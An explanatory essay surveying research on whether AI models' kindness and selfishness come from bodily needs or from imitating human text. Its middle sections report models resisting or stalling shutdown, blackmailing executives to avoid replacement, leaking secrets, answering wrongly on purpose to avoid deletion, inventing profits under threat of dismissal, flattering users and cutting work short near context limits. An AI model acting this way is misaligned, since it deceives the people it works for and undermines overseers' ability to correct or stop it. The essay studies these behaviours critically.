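### A missing body or too much approval?

A lack of bodily feeling cannot by itself make a model sycophantic, because the cold models also lacked bodies. It might still remove a restraint, since someone who remembers being seriously ill may be unwilling to let a friend believe that coughing will save her. Nobody has shown that such memories make people more honest, however, and people often flatter one another, tell white lies and soften bad news to protect a friendship. The need for company may encourage this, as people readily conform after being excluded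 in Cyberball.

Training on human approval is a more likely cause. Raters may prefer a pleasant reply to a correct one, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) argues that assuming the user is right makes a model seem more helpful. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training did not directly use approval, since the models only imitated examples. The models may have learned to please during earlier post-training, and the new examples may have strengthened the habit. GPT-4o could also have passed on its own habits when it rewrote the replies, although the researchers checked a sample of 50. Another possibility is that the link between warmth and agreement comes from human writing, where kind words often accompany agreement.

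A language model may flatter users because it was rewarded for their approval or because it learned from warm replies written by people. To separate these causes, researchers could take a model that has only learned to predict text, train copies of it on such replies, then reward some copies for approval and others for accuracy. If only the copies rewarded for approval flattered users, that reward would be the cause. If all of them did, the replies would be a more likely source. Adding replies from skilled therapists, who can disagree kindly, would show whether better examples stop the flattery.

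To test the role of the body, researchers would have to train copies of a model in the same way and give only some of them an internal variable to keep in range. People with autonomic failure could provide a human comparison. If bodily arousal helps keep people honest, these patients should agree with a mistaken friend more often than healthy people do.

### Why fluent replies seem to come from someone

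Many people talk about chatbots as if they understood or cared, even when they know that chatbots have no inner life. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, suggests that this is a reasonable inference applied to a new situation. Throughout human evolution, only beings that had to keep themselves alive and could be hurt produced fluent, responsive speech, so such speech was good evidence of a vulnerable speaker. Conversational models are the first things to produce it without being alive. Macrine predicts that people's tendency to see a mind in a system will depend on how it communicates, not on what they believe about it.

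The labelling studies fit this prediction poorly, since people reacted differently to identical words depending on who they believed had written them. But the studies measured how much people valued a reply, and a person could value it less while still sensing someone behind it.

Readers can also find a reply caring without mistaking its writer for a person, which Macrine's account does not explain. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) asked people and GPT-4 to write relationship advice. Readers usually found the people's advice more human, but instructions to sound human raised GPT-4's score by 39 per cent and the people's by only 3 per cent. A later experiment in the series found that models can write text that seems empathic but not human, or human but not empathic.

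## How do models treat others when resources run out or they face shutdown?

People who are starving or in danger sometimes turn on one another, and many stories describe this. A language model has no body to feed or protect, so it has no bodily reason to become selfish under threat, but it may still behave selfishly because it learned from those stories. One way to tell a drive from imitation is to describe the same situation differently. Rewording doesn't change whether an animal is hungry, but one extra sentence may greatly change how a model acts if it is continuing a familiar kind of story.

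### When nothing is at stake

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. People give away about 28 per cent on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of many experiments. In 2024, Matthew Jackson and his colleagues had ChatGPT play this and several similar games, and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people. Where the model differed from most people, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. It also changed its choices when the researchers described the same game differently.

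A model can't spend its winnings, so it loses nothing by sharing them. Researchers have built simulated worlds in which an agent needs the resource to keep running, to see what happens when sharing does involve a loss.

### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where every step used energy and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it had. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival. When energy was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally.

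In a harsher trial, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the grid held none. Staying still cost one unit per step, so killing the other agent could at most double the time an agent had left. The researchers ran the trial with the default instructions and again with one added sentence, which told the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of runs:

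| Model | Attacked (default) | Attacked ("game") | Shared (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six runs by default and in one of six when told it was a game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The models are also several generations behind their developers' latest ones.

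Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when an extra sentence in the prompt led the model to take the situation for a game. The same result could equally count against an instinct, because the sentence changed neither the agent's energy nor the rules, and a starving person doesn't become less hungry on hearing the word "game". One agent's message to its victim also sounds like a line from a survival story: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

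Another of their experiments makes a single survival drive even less likely. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that crossing the poison in front of it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of runs, which fits a concern with staying alive. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour half the time when energy was short, obeyed in every run.

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a robot in an isolated town with two "humans", both played by GPT-4o. Each began with 15 units of food and needed three a day to stay healthy. The researchers tested five models as the robot, three runs each, and counted wrongdoing such as theft, deception and spying. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 violations per run, nearly all of them spying. Two other models averaged less than one, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none. No robot stole food or hurt anyone.

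Even the spying is hard to attribute to the models alone, because a sample of the instructions states that avoiding death is always the top priority and that a resident could rob others. When the researchers gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100, DeepSeek-R1's first-day plans contained 36 violations across ten attempts, including 17 thefts. With a prompt encouraging ethical behaviour, the plans contained no violations.

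The robots were also bad at keeping themselves alive. On average they died after one to three days, with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten. An animal's hunger makes it eat the food it has, usually long before it considers taking another's. These robots had instructions about hunger and a number that recorded it, but neither reliably made them eat.

### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

Before the workplace test in which a "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to use blackmail, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Each model read company emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair.

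The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether it had a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company no longer shared. In a separate scenario, the model could leak secret blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal, and had a guarantee that nobody would replace it. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which some of the models did harm:

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
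|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict. The threat alone was enough to lead Claude Opus 4 and several other models to blackmail. GPT-4.1 never used blackmail merely to avoid replacement, but usually did when replacement would also have defeated its goal. GPT-4o, the most aggressive model in the starvation trial, rarely blackmailed anyone. If both tests measured a drive to survive, the same models should have behaved badly in each.

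In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 report a company's accounts and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. The models reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, three of the four invented a profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two of five. The threat was the same in good and bad years, so some of the false reports may have come from a tendency to deliver good news rather than from the threat.

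The main objection to the blackmail test is that it is contrived, and Anthropic largely concedes this. The researchers closed off the honest ways to object and revised the scenario repeatedly until two Claude models misbehaved. They also mentioned the affair so close to the shutdown that a model might have treated it as a clue it was supposed to use. But when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. Artificial scenarios might therefore make models look safer than they are. However, a model playing a character in a thriller would also write that the situation was real, so we can't tell from these statements whether the model was following a plot.

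### How the rates have moved

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so their results are less reassuring than those of later models. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. The results cover only Anthropic's models.

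*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older models used blackmail. Their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when they acted as agents they relied on what they had learned from text. They treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

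The researchers then trained a model on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. Although this material was unrelated to the test scenario, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence for imitation, because the model stood to lose as much as before. Stories can't make a starving person less hungry, though they might well affect what the person does about it.

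In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six developers and found that some models secretly sabotaged research or helped conceal fraud.

### Resisting shutdown without blackmail

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on less dramatic decisions. For example, a hospital's pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, even though the report will get it switched off. The study counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. It found such attempts in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the blackmail rates because they also include stalling. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per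 cent, often by handing the decision back to the human.

Some of the results look like a concern for survival. Agents blocked the required step in 24 per cent of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when they faced a restricted mode instead. Agents also gave deliberately wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not.

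Much of the resistance, however, protected something other than the agent itself. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, rising to 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents also resisted cost cuts that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as cuts that would remove the agents themselves. An agent that refuses to shut down may therefore be protecting its users, although it is still overruling the people in charge.

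*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned, partway through some maths problems, that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A direct instruction to allow it almost eliminated the behaviour in two of them, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance in three leading models disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped, although fear of death should have increased resistance. Zhang and colleagues, however, found more resistance to deletion, so the effect of the threat seems to depend on the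 model and on how clear and legitimate the request appears.

Models refuse shutdown requests much less often when they can check that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during programming tasks and gave them a way to verify who had sent the request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. When they gave reasons, they often cited unfinished work or doubts about the request. The least compliant model, Qwen 3.8 27B, carried on in 11.7 per cent of its command-line tasks when it could verify the request and in 47.5 per cent when it could not.

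### Do models tire?

Tired people become less willing to make an effort, and a model can also become less helpful as a conversation goes on. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues split task instructions into pieces and gave them to models one message at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent, mainly because the models became less reliable. They tended to guess at a solution before they had all the information and then stick to it. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions. The drop therefore came from how the conversation had unfolded, and it could be reversed without rest.

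Long conversations can also weaken a model's protection of vulnerable users. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might at first direct someone who mentions suicide to a helpline, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules. A tired carer may also miss something they would have noticed that morning, but tiredness makes the carer want to stop, and going home can protect both people. A model has no similar urge to end the conversation as its safeguards weaken.

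A closer parallel to a bodily drive appears when a model expects to run out of context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that its context was nearly full. It often underestimated how much was left. Cognition reduced the problem by giving the model a much larger limit and using only part of it.

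Biyani and colleagues saw similar hurrying in 2026. In one shutdown request, they told each model that it had used 95 per cent of its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and must stop at once. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In runs where models could not verify requests, this one led to more non-compliance than any other.

In these cases, a supply seems to affect behaviour before it runs out, as in allostasis. But the model is responding to an estimate of the supply or a sentence about it. If that information is wrong, the model may have nothing to correct it. A thirsty animal looks for water, and drinking eases its thirst. These models instead tried to finish the task with what they estimated was left, much as people do near a deadline.

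## Does giving artificial agents needs of their own make them help others?

The simulated robots that starved with food in hand had instructions about hunger, but nothing made an empty store matter to them. Some researchers want to build machines to which it would matter, partly because they expect a machine with needs to care more about the needs of others. The experiments so far support the narrower claim that an agent helps when another's need is part of its own motivation. The agent may not have to have needs of its own.

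### Machines that could come to harm

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots made of soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to keep itself intact, so it could judge events as good or bad for itself instead of relying only on goals its designer chose. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy in 2023. They warned that a machine that understood people's feelings without sharing them might behave like a sociopath, and argued that such a machine should also be vulnerable to harm.

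Kadambi and colleagues extend the proposal to language models. They use "internal embodiment" for an agent's lasting record of its own internal state, which could include energy, temperature and arousal. In their view, signals from the body are more than another kind of input, because an organism must keep them within narrow limits to stay alive. They observe that existing tests of embodied AI cover only dealings with the outside world, such as handling objects, and they suggest three kinds of test for the inside:

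- An agent has to keep its energy or temperature stable, by resting or looking for food, even when this interferes with its assigned task.
- Several agents share an environment in which one agent's internal state affects another's, and researchers record whether they help or share when one is in distress.
- An agent has to monitor its own state. Writing in the style of a Victorian poet would not count, and nor would criticising its own earlier answer, since it can simply read that answer.

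Helping is weak evidence of kindness when a partner's distress also harms the agent, because a selfish agent would help too, just as a tenant might fix a neighbour's leaking pipe to keep his own ceiling dry. To find out whether having needs makes an agent kind, researchers have to separate the effect of having needs from the effect of having a stake in the partner's needs.

### Sharing food with a hungry partner

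Yoshida and Man gave small simulated agents a need for food. They based their simplest experiment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner, which has no other way to get food. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent that does not eat has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry at the next step, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps, the simulation ends.

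The possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Its drive is 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. (These are the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, the shares of time the designers wanted it to spend in each state.) Yoshida and Man compared possessors that could or could not see the partner's state, and that did or did not have homeostatic coupling, which makes another agent's unmet need count as one's own:

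D = D_self + w × D_partner.

Here w is the weight the possessor gives to its partner's drive. Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it is certain to stay fed and the partner stays hungry, so D is 0.05 + 3.00w. If it passes the food, the partner becomes fed, but the possessor has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. Its own expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.345, so D is 0.345 + 0.05w. Passing gives the lower D if w is above 0.1.

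If both are hungry, eating gives 0.05 + 3.00w and passing gives 3.00 + 0.05w, so the possessor passes only if w is above 1. The same arithmetic gives the other thresholds:

| | Partner hungry | Partner fed |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor fed | passes if w is above 0.1 | passes if w is above 1 |
| Possessor hungry | passes if w is above 1 | passes if w is above 10 |

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5. At that value, a possessor that looked one step ahead would share only when it was fed and its partner was not. But their agents learned from rewards over many steps. A possessor that looks further ahead can take into account, for example, that if sharing leaves it hungry, it will be able to eat at the next step.

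In 20 training runs per condition, possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. With coupling, they kept both agents alive for long periods. Possessors with coupling that could not see the partner's state passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

The results for possessors without coupling are unsurprising, because eating is always the best choice for an agent with a w of zero. Another of Yoshida and Man's experiments had a less predictable result. Two agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Only coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner, even though agents without coupling would also have benefited from rescuing each other.

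### Does the motive have to be bodily?

Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

r = β × (fall in D_self) + βw × (fall in D_partner).

The second term is a reward for relieving the partner. An earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), describes a "homeostatic coupling term in the individual's reward function". This is the main objection to reading the result as support for artificial bodies, because D_partner could just as well be the number of errors in the partner's tax return, and an agent with the same reward would learn to correct them. The result does show that knowing about another's need is not enough and that the need also has to motivate the agent.

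If we remove D_self from the formula, so that the possessor needs nothing, every threshold in the table falls to zero and the possessor shares at any positive w. In this model, the agent's own needs only make it less willing to help, which is awkward for the proposal.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, argues that coupling is more than a reward bonus under another name. Sanyal hand-built a simpler agent that does not learn, so that every step of its decisions could be inspected. The agent chooses actions by predicting its own future condition, and its score has no explicit term for the partner's welfare. Instead, the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), feeds into the agent's own distress, which then affects the rest of its internal state. When Sanyal switched off this link or gave the agent a false reading of the partner's energy, the agent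 stopped helping, although its planning was otherwise unchanged.

These tests show that the link causes the helping, but they don't answer the objection. The agent's score includes the combined distress with a negative weight, so the designer has still built in a penalty for the partner's distress, even if it is called the agent's own.

Sanyal's more useful finding is that coupling does not always produce help. In a task with a single choice, the agent switched from eating to passing when λ reached about 0.91. In a longer task, the agent had to collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. When living and moving used little energy, it delivered the food at every λ tested from 0.25 to 1. The partner finished with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745. When energy use was medium or high, the agent did not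 help within the time available at any λ up to 1. The simulation had no randomness, so each condition had only one possible outcome, and these thresholds apply to this corridor, not to agents in general.

Coupling also looks more like personal distress than empathic concern, since the agent acts to reduce its own drive. The man upset by his companion's thirst could escape his distress by walking on ahead, but these agents could not avoid the signal because their designers had fed the partner's state directly into them. A robot that judged people's needs from their faces could lower its drive without helping, by looking away or persuading them to smile.

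### Learning to read others from one's own case

A better reason to give an agent needs is that it could use them to understand others. In another experiment, Yoshida and Man hid the partner's energy from the possessor and gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The same fixed rule produced both agents' expressions, much as members of one species tend to grimace in similar ways. The possessor knew its own energy and expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then used what it had learned to estimate its partner's energy from the partner's expression.

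In a task that involved carrying food along a row of squares, coupled possessors that used this method both to see the partner's state and to share it kept the pair alive for an average of 2,812 steps. Without the training, the possessor misread its partner and the average was 1,182. Possessors that could read the partner but had no coupling managed about 340 steps, so accurate reading did not help the partner without coupling.

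The method depends on the two agents being alike. A robot that had learned how it behaves when its battery runs low could not use that to recognise a widow's grief. Language models already learn a great deal about human distress from text, although they have no needs of their own to compare it with. Judging from people born unable to feel pain, having felt pain helps people recognise it in others most when there is no expression to read, but Yoshida and Man's agents could do nothing without an expression.

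### Guilt as a line of text

Developers can describe feelings to an agent in words instead of building needs into it. Mohammadi and Yavari tested this with a survival game in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025). They put four copies of the same model in a simulated building for 13 turns and told each that its main goal was to survive. Each agent lost one unit of power every turn. It could draw on a shared battery, give power to another agent at a discussion table, or take ten units from a forbidden grid. The researchers told the agents that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it harmed people.

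An agent needed 12.5 units to survive. In the scarcest version, each began with 10 and the battery held another 10, so all four agents could survive if each took 2.5. In the other versions, they began with 15 or 30 and already had enough to survive.

Across 570 runs with 11 models, all several generations old, the agents almost never gave one another power unless the researchers intervened. No model averaged more than 1.6 gifts per run. In the scarcest version, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents hardly ever used the grid, and more than half of them died. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used it 36 times per run, and all survived. But they also used it about 25 times per run when they started with 30 units, more than twice what they needed, so scarcity can't have been their only reason for using it.

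The researchers then gave agents two numbers named after hormones. "Cortisol" stood for guilt. It rose by 10 when an agent used the grid and fell by 1 each turn. "Endorphin" stood for satisfaction and rose when an agent gave or received power, or sat at the discussion table. When either number was high, the agent's next instructions included a short message about it. The guilt message described strong guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake".

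Mohammadi and Yavari tried this on two of the worst-behaved models and compared it with a plain prompt, which told agents at the outset that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing. The table gives averages per run in the scarcest version:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash: uses of grid | Gemini 2.0 Flash: gifts of power | Qwen 2.5 72B: uses of grid | Qwen 2.5 72B: gifts of power |
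|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 0 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Plain prompt | 8.5 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Guilt and satisfaction, with a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 0 | 20.3 | 0 |

The paper's "54%" fall in forbidden acts is a fall of 54 percentage points, from 69 to 15 per cent of turns, so the proportional drop was larger. The more than tenfold rise in cooperation is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the increase came from messages and invitations, which the measure also counts.

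Most of the effect came from guilt, since satisfaction alone left Gemini's behaviour almost unchanged. But the guilt may have worked as an instruction. The guilt value affected the agent only through a sentence that named a mistake and an impulse to put it right, without weakening the agent or using up its power, and models are heavily trained to do what their instructions suggest. The plain prompt produced more gifts than the guilt system without memory in all six comparisons (two models in three versions of the game), but clearly more use of the grid in only one.

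Mohammadi and Yavari reply that the timing of the guilt message matters. Agents with the plain prompt sometimes planned to use the grid, accept the guilt and make amends afterwards. Under the guilt system, agents got the message only after using the grid, so they couldn't plan around it. This may explain why Qwen used the grid so much more with the plain prompt in the scarcest version. However, the guilt message is still an instruction, even if its timing may make it more effective.

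This guilt also differs in timing from the guilt aversion in the trust game, which works before the act. Here, an agent gets the message only after it has used the grid. With memory, Qwen's four agents used the grid 3.9 times per run, or about once each, as we would expect if the message prevented only repeat offences. A single use also gave an agent enough power to survive, so it sacrificed nothing by stopping there.

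Researchers could test the instruction explanation by showing the guilty sentence to agents that had done nothing wrong. If those agents also apologised and gave away power, the sentence would be causing the behaviour. Researchers could also make the number affect agents without words, for example by having guilt drain an agent's power until the agent repaired the harm.

### Treating others like oneself

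Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, changed a model's internal activity directly. They were inspired by evidence that extreme altruists show more overlap in the anterior insula between their responses to their own pain and to other people's. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they concerned. In one pair, the first prompt has the model planning to steal an object and suggesting a room to itself. In the second, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then trained the model to reduce the difference between its activity on the two prompts.

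The researchers then tested whether models would mislead Bob about where an expensive object was when they wanted it for themselves. The table shows how often they did:

| Model | Before | After asking it to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models still distinguished Bob's beliefs from their own. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, they reported where Bob thought it was with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The two larger models also almost entirely stopped giving deceptive answers in a treasure hunt and an escape-room puzzle, neither of which was in their training. The smallest model still gave deceptive answers nearly every time in the treasure hunt.

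This is good evidence about deception in one kind of story, but not about kindness. The training prompts were close to the test, and someone planning a theft would direct himself to the room with the valuable object. A model that learned to give Bob the same answer would pass without any regard for him. Honesty towards a burglar also doesn't obviously help anyone else. A model without needs has no welfare of its own to look after, so treating others like itself would not be enough to make it look after them.

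### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He thinks people will not be able to keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, who can hardly ignore its crying. He said he did not know how to build such an instinct but thought researchers should work on it.

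Hinton's proposal starts from care for someone else, whereas Man and Damasio's starts from the machine's own survival. In Yoshida and Man's formula, Hinton's proposal requires a large w but nothing of D_self. Evidence from mice gives some support to separating care for others from an animal's own needs, since the cells that track a need for company did not respond to pups as they did to separation and reunion.

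Parental care has drawbacks as a model for AI, though. Mothers favour their own young and may attack others to protect them, so an AI with this instinct would have to regard everyone as its child. Parents also overrule children for their own good. A baby can bring its mother by crying, but it can't decide what she does next. Hinton's comparison therefore supports building machines to protect people more than it supports building them to obey.

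### The case against artificial needs

In 2026, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen wrote about the dangers of AI in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, which includes a post titled "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" and subtitled "and Why That Matters for Existential Risk". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that the values of living things grew out of their need to keep taking in resources and getting rid of waste to survive. An AI system gets its goals from its users and has no self to protect against disturbance. On this view, intelligence is the ability to solve problems and does not bring selfish aims with it, but giving machines needs of their own would give them a motive for such aims.

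*Modelling the Threat from AI* treats that step as the main danger. It warns that machines that sought energy and copied themselves could become invasive and unpredictable well before they were superintelligent. It recommends engineering standards that forbid AI systems from gathering energy directly from their surroundings, and worldwide audits of energy use to detect any that do. A soft robot that fed itself like an animal would be an obvious candidate for such a ban.

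The one-step calculation for the food-sharing agents illustrates the worry on a small scale. If w is between 0.1 and 1, a possessor shares with a hungry partner while it is fed, but not once it is hungry itself. A person who depended on such an agent could lose its help when its own supply runs out, and they might be in trouble at the same time.

A system without needs is not necessarily safe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts that a well-meaning AI could adopt harmful goals as steps towards the one its user had set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that self-protection can be useful even to a system that feels no fear or ambition, because it can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. It adds that having this incentive doesn't mean a particular system will act on it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that three research groups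 independently saw self-protective behaviour when testing AI agents, but that this doesn't mean the agents want to survive. GPT-4.1, for example, blackmailed an executive only when being replaced would also have defeated its goal.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, sees artificial agents' lack of needs as a fault in itself. He argues that real motivation belongs to living things, in which thinking and staying alive are one physical process. He thinks simulated agents are prone to reward hacking, or cheating to earn a reward, because they have no motivation of their own. But bodies can be fooled too. Sham drinking relieves an animal's thirst without hydrating it. That effect wore off with repetition, so a real need may eventually correct such errors, but the agent would have to keep satisfying that need.

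The objection to giving artificial agents needs is strongest when an agent would have to compete with people to meet them. Designers can program a household robot to ask for power when its battery is low and shut down safely if nobody responds. They can instead train it to keep itself running, but that would give it a reason to resist being unplugged.

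## Does kindness learned from text generalise differently from kindness rooted in bodily feeling?

Generalisation here means how far behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. A child who learns to share toys at nursery and later gives half a sandwich to a hungry stranger has generalised. So has a model that learned consideration in ordinary chats and stays considerate when running a company's email. A robot that shares its power in every test may still act differently in a situation its designers never tried.

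One hypothesis is that bodily feeling makes kindness reliable. Seeing someone hurt upsets most people, even in unfamiliar situations, so their kindness should extend to new cases. A model has learned only how kind people write. If the hypothesis is correct, a model will often know what is right but fail to do it, change character after a little training, and not repair harm it causes unless told to.

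The rival hypothesis is that models absorb the patterns that feeling leaves in human writing. If so, they should show even the biases that feeling causes in people, such as caring more about one named victim than about thousands reported as a statistic. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since a model might absorb these biases and still have little to keep it kind.

### Social instincts as a separate reward

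The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that copying human behaviour does not reproduce what drives it. He imagines someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it only if they want some. Knowing what Ahmed thinks or feels doesn't change this, because a hunter can also work out what prey is thinking without sympathising with it. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or want to do what everyone else is doing.

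Byrnes attributes this further reaction to innate rewards. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he locates these mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make eating rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. He thinks the same regions hold the drives behind compassion, friendship and spite, while the cortex and several other regions do the learning. *Social drives 1* divides one of the proposed social circuits into four kinds of reward, including one for sympathy and one for pleasure at other people's misfortune, so this system would not make people reliably kind. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, another researcher similarly suggests that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain.

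Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, involves no such rewards. A model that learns to predict the word "sorry" will write "sorry" in the same context, without wanting to imitate anyone. People, by contrast, imitate selectively. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

Byrnes accepts that imitation makes today's models mostly nice, because people who write kindly usually go on behaving kindly. He also thinks models owe most of their abilities to imitation. In an example with partly invented numbers, a model's chance of proving a hard theorem is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 1 in 1,000 after pretraining and 30 per cent after post-training. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and post-training by only 300.

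He expects this to change as developers rely more on rewarding success. Raters who reward pleasant replies can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that would turn to betrayal at the first opportunity, because the replies look the same. Rewarding a model for completing a task by any means may favour the second kind. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that a system able to invent new sciences for centuries would have to choose ideas by their results, and that the influence of human writing would gradually fade. One commenter replied that people also learn from results without becoming ruthless, and that a model might keep something like their social instincts from imitating them early in training. Current models can't settle the disagreement because it is mostly about systems that nobody has built.

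Even if Byrnes is right, kindness may not need a body. He hopes programmers will learn to write a reward function that makes kindness seem good in itself, though he calls this an unsolved problem. A program with that reward would not need hunger, pain or organs. Yoshida and Man's agents had a crude version of it, since they were rewarded for relieving a partner. In people, the reward for sympathy may lie close to the brain's controls for hunger without depending on them.

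### Choosing a character from text

Anthropic defends a different view in *The persona selection model*. During pretraining, a model learns to write many characters, because continuing a story or a forum argument requires some idea of what each person in it wants. Post-training then refines one of them, the assistant. Each training reply is evidence about what sort of character would write it, and training makes the model more likely to write as that sort of character.

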